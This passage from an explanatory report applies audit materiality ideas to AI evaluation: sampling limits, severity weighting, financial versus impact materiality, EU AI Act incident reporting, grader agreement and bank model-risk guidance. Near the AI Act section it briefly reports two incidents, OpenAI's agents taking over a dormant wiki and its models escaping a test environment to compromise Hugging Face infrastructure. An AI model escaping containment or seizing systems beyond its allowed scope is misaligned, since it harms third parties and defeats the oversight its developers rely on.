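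Monetary-unit sampling would probably catch this. The 8,000 invoices have a recorded total of $1.2 million, so about 24 of the 1,000 selected dollars would belong to them. Each invoice is overstated by 20% of its recorded amount, so the projected misstatement would be about 24 × 20% × $50,000 = $240,000, which matches the actual total. But someone reviewing the invoices one at a time might dismiss each $30 error as trivial. With AI systems, it makes more sense to apply the clearly trivial amount to the combined total of errors that share a cause.

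Repetition causes more trouble when the tests resemble one another, as NOHARM's variants of the same patient cases do. If an evaluator rewords each of 100 medical questions ten times and finds no failures in the 1,000 tests, the upper limit is 0.3% if the versions are independent, but 3% if the model always treats them alike. A common approximation from survey statistics covers the cases in between:

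effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of versions of each question, and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. If r is 0.5, the 1,000 tests give as much information as about 180 independent tests, and the upper limit is about 1.6%.

The average failure rate, even if known exactly, doesn't show whether failures will happen together. If 200 pharmacies each have a 1% chance of getting the maximum dose of a new drug wrong, and their pharmacists make mistakes independently, about two pharmacies will be wrong, and other doctors and pharmacists may notice. If all 200 rely on the same AI system, and it has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average is still two, but usually none will be wrong and occasionally all 200 will be. A health service that could cope with two pharmacies giving the wrong dose might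 not be able to cope with 200.

An auditor also has the advantage of looking back at a finished year and sampling the same purchases that the opinion will cover. GAO warns that if the list an auditor samples from doesn't match the recorded account, the auditor can draw conclusions only about the list. An AI evaluator usually tests a system before people use it, and later the developer may update the model or users may start asking different questions. The 3/n limit doesn't apply after such changes.

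Repeated errors are at least easier to investigate. If an AI system overlooked a discount on an invoice, its developer can often run the same system on every similar invoice, find the other errors and fix the cause, whereas an auditor who finds that a tired clerk mistyped an invoice can't easily tell which others the clerk got wrong. After finding an error, a sensible evaluator would search for others like it and judge the error's importance by how many people it would reach before someone fixed it.

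### Harms that have no dollar value

Monetary-unit sampling is more likely to select expensive items, which is right for purchases but can be dangerous elsewhere. If a hospital used it to check orders written by an AI system, a $30,000 operation would be 500 times as likely to be selected as a $60 prescription for a blood thinner, though a tenfold dose of the blood thinner could kill the patient. The method also never selects items with a recorded value of zero, which would include every answer from a free chatbot, so auditors have to examine such items separately.

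An evaluator could replace the dollars with severity weights. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them about doses. If each dose answer has a weight of 24 and every other answer has a weight of 1, the dose answers make up 73% of the total weight of 33,000. A random sample of 500 answers would include about 50 dose answers. If the evaluator randomly selected 500 units of weight instead, about 364 of the selections would fall on dose answers.

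Because each unit of weight is equally likely to be selected, the share of selections that are wrong estimates the severity-weighted error rate. If none of the 500 is wrong, the upper limit on that rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. In this example, 0.6% of the total weight equals about eight wrong answers about doses, a figure that a hospital can judge much more easily than a percentage.

The method depends on accurate weights, though. GAO generally uses monetary-unit sampling only when an error can't be larger than the item's recorded amount. A severity weight would therefore have to reflect the worst harm an answer could do, not the typical harm. If the evaluator gave questions about herbal remedies a weight of 1 because most remedies are harmless, a question about one that interacts badly with a heart drug would probably never be tested.

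Sampling by dollar value or by weight won't find something that is missing. An auditor who samples recorded purchases can't discover a purchase that the company never recorded. The PCAOB suggests starting from a source that should include the missing purchase, such as the payments the company made after the end of the year. Similarly, an evaluator looking for omissions in a chatbot's advice has to start from the patient's case and work out what a good answer would include, as the physicians did for NOHARM.

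## Whose harm counts

Auditors can add up errors in dollars because they protect investors, who mostly care about money. Under US securities law, harm to anyone else is material only if it could affect investors, usually by costing the company money. AI errors often harm patients, job applicants and other people who own no shares in the company responsible.

Suppose a chatbot's dosing errors injure 200 people and do $100,000 of harm to each, or $20 million in total. If one person in 20 sues and wins the full amount, the developer pays $1 million. That is 0.25% of annual pre-tax income for a developer that earns $400 million, and 10% for one that earns $10 million. The injuries would probably be immaterial to the first company's investors and material to the second's, although the patients are hurt just as badly in both cases.

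They could still become material to the larger company if they led regulators to ban the chatbot or showed that managers had ignored warnings, but only because of what the ban or the managers' conduct would mean for investors.

### Financial, impact and double materiality

Importance to investors is called financial materiality. The alternative is impact materiality, which depends on the effect on people and the environment, whether or not investors lose money. Double materiality requires companies to apply both tests and report anything that passes either one. The tests might give these results for a large AI company:

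| Event | Financial materiality | Impact materiality |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw halves the company's sales but injures nobody | Material | Immaterial |
| Dosing errors injure 200 people and cost 0.25% of income | Probably immaterial | Material |
| Driving software kills ten people, and regulators ban it | Material | Material |

Supporters of financial materiality argue that AI errors should rarely harm other people without also harming the company, because harm to others eventually leads to fines, lawsuits or lost sales. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens with AI by comparing incidents with what companies had told investors.

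### Matching AI incidents to company filings

The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They also collected 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. They excluded 6,771 incidents that involved no company that files with the SEC and another 329 that lacked a suitable filing before or after the incident, which left 1,901.

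Public companies must describe their material risks in their filings, but before an incident they can describe only the kind of harm that might happen. The researchers therefore sorted incidents and warnings into the same 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security flaws. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the sorting. On 100 incidents, it agreed with a human at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

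Two of the incidents, both in November 2024, involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet disclosed that type of risk both before and after, so the incident counted as covered. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after, so the incident counted as missed.

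| When the company disclosed the risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and after it | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as malfunctions, false answers and security flaws. They did so for 2% of harms to social systems, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. Companies missed 41% of the incidents that harmed individuals or organizations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

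The same gap appears within individual companies. Before the incidents happened, Alphabet had disclosed the risk type for 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms. The figures were 61% and 4% for Meta, and 60% and 0% for Microsoft. Differences between companies therefore can't explain most of the gap.

Allmendinger and colleagues think this is probably because companies disclose harms when someone can make them pay compensation. A person whose privacy a company violates may be able to claim it, but few people could sue over a general decline in the quality of news. Fraud also has identifiable victims, yet companies missed 42% of fraud incidents. In most of them, a user or outsider had misused the system, for example to run scam advertisements on Facebook, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

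Disclosure is improving overall, but barely for social harms. Companies failed to disclose 68% of all incidents in 2022 and 26% in the first half of 2026. They failed to disclose 99% of social harms before 2024 and 96% since then.

### What the matching cannot show

A company's filing can match an incident by mentioning that kind of risk without telling investors anything useful about it. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a match for an incident in which Bing's chatbot made things up in long conversations. In a check of 94 covered incidents, two language models each classified the matched passage as describing the harm in 89, but nearly half of the passages were this general. Companies also rarely updated their warnings after an incident, and only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led to a revision that referred to the particular product, technology or harm.

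The 2% figure for social harms depends heavily on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of social harms that companies missed fell from 98% to 58%. When any mention of AI harm counted, the share fell to 33%, compared with 20% for system failures. The researchers object that, with broad categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to the news media. That is a good reason to prefer the narrow categories, but companies that missed a social harm had often warned investors about some other AI harm.

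The study also can't show whether companies broke the law, because the researchers did not observe what the incidents cost. A missed incident may have cost the company nothing, or it may have cost something the company failed to disclose. Amazon had disclosed the risk type in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72. These companies are so large that one incident may well be immaterial to their investors.

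The timing of the disclosures weakens the claim that companies respond to their own financial risk. The researchers found 972 cases of a company starting to disclose a type of risk. Only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at the same company, and 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Many companies may have added warnings because AI was getting so much attention, rather than because they had worked out what its errors would cost them.

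The incident databases rely on news reports, so they miss harms that nobody reported. The comparison also leaves out companies that did not file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### How the European standards grade an impact

The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) use double materiality, so companies need a way to decide which impacts are important enough to report. The version that the EU adopted in 2023 has four criteria for a harmful impact:

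- **Scale** is how grave the harm is.
- **Scope** is how widespread it is, such as the number of people affected.
- **Irremediable character** is how hard it would be to restore the people or the environment to their earlier condition.
- **Likelihood** matters only for harm that has not happened yet.

The first three make up severity, and any one of them alone can make an impact severe. For potential harm to human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood. If a facial recognition system has a small chance of sending an innocent person to prison and a large chance of delaying travellers by ten minutes, the company should prioritise the risk of imprisonment. Under US securities law, which balances probability and magnitude, a low enough probability could make that risk immaterial.

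The human rights rule makes it harder to dismiss rare, terrible failures, which are easy for AI evaluators to overlook. Taken literally, though, it would rank a one-in-a-billion chance of a death above a near-certain loss of someone's sight. That would be absurd, so companies still have to decide when a risk is too remote to matter.

None of the standards' ten topics is specific to AI, so a company would have to report an AI error under a topic such as workers or consumers. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that companies are less likely to treat harm to communities as material than harm to workers or consumers. Companies using double materiality could therefore report the social harms missing from SEC filings but might still overlook many of them.

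### The simplified European rules

The EU has since cut back its sustainability reporting rules. Following proposals made in February 2025, it first gave many companies that had not started reporting a two-year delay. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover.

The European Commission adopted shorter sustainability reporting standards on July 3, 2026. They cut mandatory data points by more than 60%, according to *The European Commission has adopted revised sustainability reporting standards* by PANA, the Polish audit regulator. However, EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* reports that they keep double materiality.

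The European Parliament and the Council of the EU had until September 4 to object, and neither did. According to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026), only publication in the EU's Official Journal then remained. Companies must use the revised standards for financial years beginning in 2027 or later. They may also use them for 2026 once the standards are in force, according to EFRAG's *European Commission Publishes Delegated Act on Revised ESRS*. Fewer companies will have to report, and they will report less, but harm to outsiders still counts even if it costs investors nothing.

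### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a threshold that doesn't depend on investors at all. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
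- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some systems for hiring or credit scoring, must report serious incidents to national authorities. They must do so as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident, or that it is reasonably likely to have done so. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the latest dates, which run from when the provider or the organization using the system learns of the incident:

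| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of laws that protect individuals | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The company's size does not affect whether an incident is serious. One death qualifies whether the provider earns $10 million or $10 billion. The definition also has no severity weights, so applying it does not require deciding how many injuries equal a death.

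An incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm. If an AI system recommends ten times the right dose and a pharmacist notices, the error probably doesn't count, even though the next pharmacist might miss it. US securities law is better in this respect, because shareholders don't have to prove that a misleading statement changed a vote.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models partly fills this gap. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the code also covers near misses. Developers who have signed the code must reassess their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable.

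### When the reporting duty applies

The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems formally began on August 2, 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, kept the start date for reporting but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until they take effect, it is hard to see which providers would have to report.

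Even then, the Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. For AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because separate medical device rules cover injuries.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, already have a different duty. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the July amendments did not postpone it.

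In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its AI agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis argues that the incident did not obviously meet the legal definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and there was no known breach of fundamental rights. The Commission did not say which provision the report came under. A developer may prefer to report a doubtful case, especially since filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the code of practice.

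In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. A threshold based on completed harm can easily exclude an event that matters mainly as a warning of future harm.

### The case for the investor standard

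The investor standard has the advantage of a single audience. A company that writes for investors can ask whether a fact would affect their decisions about its shares. If it also writes for patients, workers and neighbours, it has to consider several kinds of decisions, and its report could fill with the trivial information that Justice Marshall feared.

Money also gives investors a common unit, whereas nobody can add a wrongful arrest to a polluted river.

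The investor standard is also easier to enforce. Investors who lose money because of a misleading statement can estimate their losses and sue, and the SEC can bring its own cases. A neighbour who suffers from pollution may have a claim over the pollution itself, but would find it much harder to show what harm the company caused by failing to report it.

Disclosure to investors can also protect other people. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found that injuries at US mines fell after mine operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But Congress had specifically required those records, so the operators did not have to decide whether the injuries were material to investors.

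### The case against it for AI errors

The main problem with applying the investor standard to AI errors is that the cost to the company can be a very poor measure of the harm. That cost depends on whether victims discover the error, can afford a lawyer and have a legal claim. If a court made it harder to sue over bad medical advice, the same injuries would become less material.

A large company can do more harm before that harm becomes material to its investors. For a company that earns $100 billion a year, a threshold of 5% of income is $5 billion. Its AI systems may reach hundreds of millions of people, so the company that could do the most damage may also have the highest threshold. Qualitative factors can lower the threshold, but they too concern what matters to investors.

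Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could make more harms financially material by fining companies for them. The AI Act already allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI. Large fines would probably make companies more attentive. But a regulator would first have to judge the impact of harms to decide which ones deserve a fine and how large it should be, so fines can't replace impact materiality.

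### Comparing impacts without a common unit

Impact materiality includes the people whom the investor standard leaves out, but it makes different harms hard to compare. Suppose a company scores three impacts from 1 to 5 on each of the European severity criteria:

| Impact | Scale | Scope | Difficulty of remedy | Scores added | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot leaks five million email addresses | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
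| A hiring tool wrongly rejects 2,000 applicants | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| A dosing tool kills one patient | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 25 |

If the company adds the scores, the death ranks first and the rejected applicants last, but multiplying them puts the rejected applicants first. Neither formula is obviously right, because the scores only show which harms are more or less serious on each measure. A scope of 4 doesn't mean twice as many people as a scope of 2 unless someone defines it that way. A company that wanted to play down the death could choose to multiply, much as an auditor could choose a convenient base amount.

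Some harms can be measured in a shared unit. Health economists compare injuries and illnesses by the years of healthy life people lose, and this measure could help an evaluator compare two dosing errors. It would be much less useful for comparing a dosing error with a wrongful arrest or a loss of privacy.

Separate thresholds for different kinds of harm, like those in the AI Act, avoid most of these comparisons. An authority can treat both a death and a serious breach of fundamental rights as reportable without deciding which is worse. But a hospital choosing between a system that occasionally injures patients and one that more often exposes their medical records still has to compare the two harms.

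## Whether people and models agree on severity

Severity is a matter of judgement, so if two graders would score the same error very differently, the result depends partly on who did the grading. Auditors and investors vary widely in how large an error they consider material. Experts who grade AI errors seem to agree more, though less than some headline figures suggest. LLM graders often agree with one another because they make the same mistakes.

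### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same answer, but this can be high by chance. If two raters each call 90% of errors mild and 10% severe, choosing at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far raters agree beyond chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters actually agree on 91% of the errors, kappa is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. Weighted versions of kappa give partial credit for near misses, such as when one rater chooses "mild" and the other "moderate".

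Researchers often use the intraclass correlation to measure agreement on numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than between the raters, and it is 1 if the raters always give identical scores.

Neither measure can show that the raters are right. Two doctors who learned the same wrong dose will agree perfectly about it.

### Auditors, managers and investors

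*A Meta-Analysis Of Empirical Materiality Studies* (Vance, 2011) combined 42 US studies covering 14,033 decisions by 6,762 people. In some studies, people judged invented cases, and in others, researchers worked out the thresholds from published accounts and auditors' files. Thresholds averaged 8.5% of net income and ranged from 0.44% to 54.64%. Two-thirds of the decisions were above the familiar 5%.

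| Group | Average threshold | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, controllers and board members | 7.0% | 1.1% to 17.4% |
| Lawyers and judges | 7.7% | 2.0% to 13.0% |
| Investment bankers, analysts and others | 7.8% | 4.0% to 20.0% |
| Auditors | 9.2% | 2.2% to 26.4% |
| Bankers and credit managers | 10.8% | 4.0% to 20.0% |

The group averages differ by less than four percentage points, while the range for auditors alone is 24 points. Vance found no statistically significant differences between the groups.

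Some of the spread is reasonable because the studies asked about different accounting problems. The average threshold was 4.3% for bribes and 15.2% for leases, although the lease figure comes from only 81 decisions. A bribe can be material at a much smaller amount, so using a lower threshold for bribes isn't inconsistent.

But people also disagree when they judge the same problems. Brennan and Gray's *The Impact of Materiality* summarizes two surveys from 1987. One covered 56 judges, 90 lawyers and 121 accountants, and the other covered 50 accountants, 55 bank officials, 46 credit managers and 50 financial analysts. Neither found a consensus among the groups.

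More recent experiments suggest that auditors are more lenient than the people they are supposed to protect. Marcus Doxey and Chez Sealy describe one in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Comparing Auditors’ and Users’ Materiality Judgments* (2023). Users rated every disclosure as more material than auditors did, and the gap was wider for social and environmental information than for financial information. Auditors, unlike users, gave less weight to information in words than to information in figures. They also rated a disclosure as less material when it needed only a limited review instead of a full audit. That makes little sense, since the amount of checking doesn't change how much readers care about the disclosure.

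In *Asymmetric Investor Materiality and the Effects of Disclosure*, non-professional investors had lower materiality thresholds than auditors typically use, and lower ones for bad news than for good news. The gap narrowed when investors saw the auditor's threshold. They may have learned from it, or simply moved towards the only number they were shown.

Not every study has found a gap. Brennan and Gray describe a 1998 study in which auditors' and investors' judgements were similar. But its researchers inferred the investors' views from share prices, which combine the trades of many people and can hide disagreement among them.

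### Experience and guidance

According to Brennan and Gray, an error's size relative to income influences auditors most. Their history with a company also matters. In a survey of 67 accountants, thresholds were higher when a company had kept the same auditor. Experience with a company can therefore make an auditor more lenient, even though it should help the auditor understand the business.

Experienced investors don't necessarily understand materiality either. In *The effect of audit materiality disclosures on investors' decision making*, Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) asked 246 professional investors whether a fund should change its 3% holding in an invented company. Some saw an audit report with a materiality threshold of 4% of pre-tax income, some saw a threshold of 10%, and some saw none.

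Publishing a threshold had no overall effect on investors' decisions. Those who saw the 10% threshold chose an average holding of 3.50%, compared with 3.28% for those who saw the 4% threshold, even though a higher threshold usually means less thorough testing. In two follow-up experiments with 91 UK investors, fewer than 10% understood, as auditing standards assume they do, how materiality relates to the auditor's work and the risk of error.

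Firms' manuals probably do make auditors more consistent. Christensen and colleagues note that in the inspected US audits Choudhary and colleagues studied, thresholds based on pre-tax income averaged 5.31%, with a standard deviation of 1.24 percentage points. That is a much narrower spread than in Vance's studies. But these are thresholds for whole audits, and two auditors with the same threshold can still disagree about whether a particular error hides a trend or matters for other reasons. Auditors in a firm who follow the same manual can also all be wrong by the same amount.

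Other guidance can backfire, such as reminding auditors to judge materiality from an investor's point of view, as they are supposed to do. *Motivated Perspective Taking* (Altiero, Kang and Peecher, 2023) tested this reminder. When an error broke no qualitative criterion, auditors who received the reminder were less likely to call it material than auditors who didn't. In a second experiment, the reminder also made auditors more lenient about errors that were well above the tolerable misstatement and did break a qualitative criterion. The researchers think auditors used the investor's perspective to justify the conclusion that managers wanted.

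### Physicians' ratings in NOHARM

Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance among NOHARM's physicians on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but ratings could count as concordant even when the physicians disagreed about severity. The researchers counted three ratings as concordant if they fell within a three-point range, such as 7, 8 and 9. On the benchmark's nine-point scale, those ratings mean that leaving out the action would be a mild, moderate or severe error, respectively.

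Any three physicians who rate an action 7 or higher therefore count as concordant, however much they disagree about severity. The 95.5% figure is good evidence that the physicians agreed on which actions were right and wrong, but weak evidence that they agreed on how much each one mattered.

By a stricter, more informative measure, the three ratings were identical, or two were identical and the third was one point away, in 84% of cases. If physicians agreed that an action was appropriate and then chose 7, 8 or 9 at random, their ratings would be this close 56% of the time. So they agreed about severity more than chance would predict, though one point can still make a large difference.

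Suppose, as before, that a case has four appropriate actions with weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1, and a model leaves out only the most important. Its recall is 10 ÷ 34, or 29%. If one of the three physicians had rated the missing action 8 instead of 9, it would no longer count as severe, because severe ratings have to be unanimous. Its weight would fall to 8, and the model's recall would nearly double, to 10 ÷ 18, or 56%.

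Random differences like this partly cancel out over 100 cases, but shared habits don't. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and came mainly from specialists at academic medical centres. Doctors at a small rural clinic might disagree with them about which tests are essential.

The benchmark's LLM grader agreed with physicians about whether an answer included a particular action at a weighted kappa of 0.804, slightly above the 0.784 between the physicians themselves. The grader didn't judge severity, because the physicians had already done so.

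### People and LLM graders in ERRORQUAKE

Wang did ask LLM graders to judge severity, and compared them with three human experts:

| Graders | Intraclass correlation for one grader | For the average |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.66 | 0.85 (three people) |
| LLM graders | 0.374 | 0.545 (two models) |

The averages are more reliable because one grader's random mistakes partly cancel another's. The standard formula is

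reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of graders and r is the reliability of one. By this formula, it would take about ten LLM graders to match three people.

The comparison isn't exact because the people scored 519 answers chosen to cover the whole range of severity, while the LLM figures come from about 60,000 answers. A wide range of severity tends to raise the intraclass correlation, because graders can easily tell a perfect answer from an invented one. The people might have agreed less on the larger set.

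Averaging also can't correct a bias that all the graders share. A score of 2, the middle of the scale, is meant for moderate factual errors. When LLM graders gave this score, it was too harsh 33.5% of the time, compared with 13.7% for people. Averaging the scores of ten equally harsh graders would give a consistent result that was still too high.

The human experts agreed more on the type of error than on its severity. When they sorted errors into six types, such as fabrications, their kappa was 0.83. For severity, the weighted kappa between pairs of experts was about 0.65, even with partial credit for near misses. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the scales differ, but they suggest that an evaluator can trust a label like "fabrication" more than a severity score of 2.5.

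### Errors in image descriptions

Models can also disagree with people about which kinds of error are worse. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 Chinese university students to rate descriptions of pictures from 0 to 100. Each description had one error, in a person's gender or age, or in the colour or type of their clothing. GPT-4o and Doubao, a Chinese model, rated the same descriptions. A lower score means a worse error:

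| Error | People | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Clothing colour | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Clothing type | 53 | 59 | 35 |

People considered the wrong colour much worse than the wrong age, while GPT-4o treated them as about equally bad. Of the models tested, only Doubao ranked the four types in the same order as people, and only in a text-only version of the test. Even then, it distinguished between most of them less clearly than people did.

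The text-only version gave graders a correct description instead of the picture. For an age error, this raised GPT-4o's average score from 46 to 78, while the human graders' average fell from 53 to 51. A pass mark chosen using one version could give very different results with the other, even though the errors were the same.

People's judgments of severity also vary between studies. In a similar study from 2020, people considered colour errors the worst, followed by gender, clothing type and age. Sun and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because they ran their test in a laboratory instead of online and didn't show a correct description next to the picture.

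Raters probably also differ because they aren't told what the descriptions are for. The wrong shirt colour could ruin a search for a missing child but hardly matters in a holiday photo caption. Without knowing what decision a description will inform, each rater has to guess what "severe" means.

### Graders that repeat one another's mistakes

Adding graders reduces errors only if the graders make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time, even though the graders agree perfectly.

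LLM graders seem to be closer to the second case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models" and three inexpensive LLM graders with human raters on about 5,000 judgements about essays, conversations, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. The decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, choose from a list of permitted answers and give a confidence level.

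The LLM graders usually repeated the errors that each decision model was most confident about. They gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive LLM graders repeated the errors too. Sending a decision model's least certain answers to an LLM grader improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader.

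Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the human ratings. For one set of conversations, the average weighted kappa was 0.61 among automated graders, 0.35 between those graders and the human ratings, and only 0.29 among the human raters. When people disagree that much, a model that departs from their average isn't necessarily wrong. Unreliable human ratings are a less convincing explanation for a set of essays, where the average was 0.50 among the human raters, 0.38 among the graders, and only 0.18 between the graders and the people.

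Rao and Callison-Burch tested how well answers met written criteria, not how severe errors were, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for severity. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that three LLM graders provide three independent checks, even if they come from different companies. It would help to have people grade a random sample that includes answers on which all the models agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss the mistakes that the models share.

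### Facts, consequences and values

Graders who disagree about severity may be disagreeing about different things. Suppose a chatbot recommends a painkiller without clearly warning that it can cause bleeding in people who take blood thinners. One grader calls this severe and another calls it mild.

Raters may disagree about the facts, such as whether "check with your pharmacist" counts as a warning. A written rubric can settle much of this disagreement by defining what counts and giving examples. The two raters of Hausa medical answers disagreed in this way about whether garbled text was harmful, and an explicit rule resolved it.

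The graders may instead disagree about the consequences. One expects pharmacists to catch nearly every dangerous combination, and the other has seen them miss several. A rubric can tell both graders to assume the same catch rate, but if that rate is wrong, their scores will be consistently wrong. A panel can do better if its members have different experience, since their mistakes are more likely to cancel out. Data on how often pharmacists catch the problem would be better still.

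Two graders may also disagree about values. Both might accept that a stronger warning would prevent one serious bleed but lead 200 other people to stop taking a painkiller they could have used safely. They could still disagree about whether the warning is worth it. Even if a rubric makes them apply the same answer, it can't show that the answer is right.

A panel's average can hide this kind of disagreement. If half the members score an error 0 and the other half score it 4, the average is 2, which no member chose. The choice of members matters more than their number. If auditors are more lenient than investors, adding more auditors gives a more precise estimate of auditors' views but doesn't bring it closer to investors' views. A panel that grades medical errors should therefore probably include patients as well as doctors, at least when judging which harms are worse.

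Written reasons help an evaluator tell these disagreements apart. A score of 3 doesn't show whether the grader missed a sentence, distrusts pharmacists or cares a great deal about pain, but a short explanation might. The evaluator can then correct the mistake, look for data on the pharmacists, and report the disagreement about pain instead of just averaging the scores.

Graders can also write reasons to defend a conclusion they already wanted, as the auditors in Altiero and colleagues' experiments seem to have done. One precaution is to hide whose system they are grading. Wang's human experts didn't know which model had written each answer or what score the LLM graders had given it, so they had less opportunity to favour a model or copy a score.

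## Applying a materiality test to an AI system

An evaluator who has graded a system's errors still has to decide whether the system is good enough to use. In 2026, US bank regulators, researchers who want independent audits of AI companies, and researchers who want hospitals to audit clinical AI each published a partial answer. An evaluator can combine these answers with auditors' materiality rules into a step-by-step test. The test works well for invoices, less well for medical advice, and least well for a general-purpose chatbot.

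### How US banks grade their models

Banks use statistical models for tasks such as predicting which borrowers will default, and they can't check every model equally closely. In April the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, they advise banks to match the amount of checking to each model's materiality, which depends on two things:

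- **Exposure** is how much the model's output affects the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio involved.
- **Purpose** is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't.

Exposure resembles an auditor's dollar threshold, and purpose resembles the qualitative factors. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. More material models need more rigorous testing and oversight. The regulators also want banks to assess their models together, because several models may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time.

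The guidance helps a bank decide how hard to look for errors, but not which errors are acceptable. The regulators also define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so harm that costs nobody money, such as a loss of privacy, doesn't fit the definition.

The guidance isn't binding, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also leaves out generative AI (such as chatbots) and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC sent the same guidance to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and said that regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use these systems.

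In November the OCC covered these systems in a separate framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). It uses the government's new term "super intelligence", which includes everything officials used to call artificial intelligence. The agency suggests that a bank could tighten its controls as the potential consequences of a failure grow, and may classify risks by those consequences instead of by how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

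Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors, including the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse the decision. Besides average performance, monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause material harm. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that examiners must match their work to the materiality of each use, but that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar plans. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September.

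### Levels of confidence in an AI audit

Even a careful auditor can miss errors, so readers need to know how thoroughly the auditor looked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four assurance levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models:

| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually a few weeks | Anything the company hides; gaps between its documents and its practices | $300,000 to $600,000 |
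| 2: moderate | Months | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
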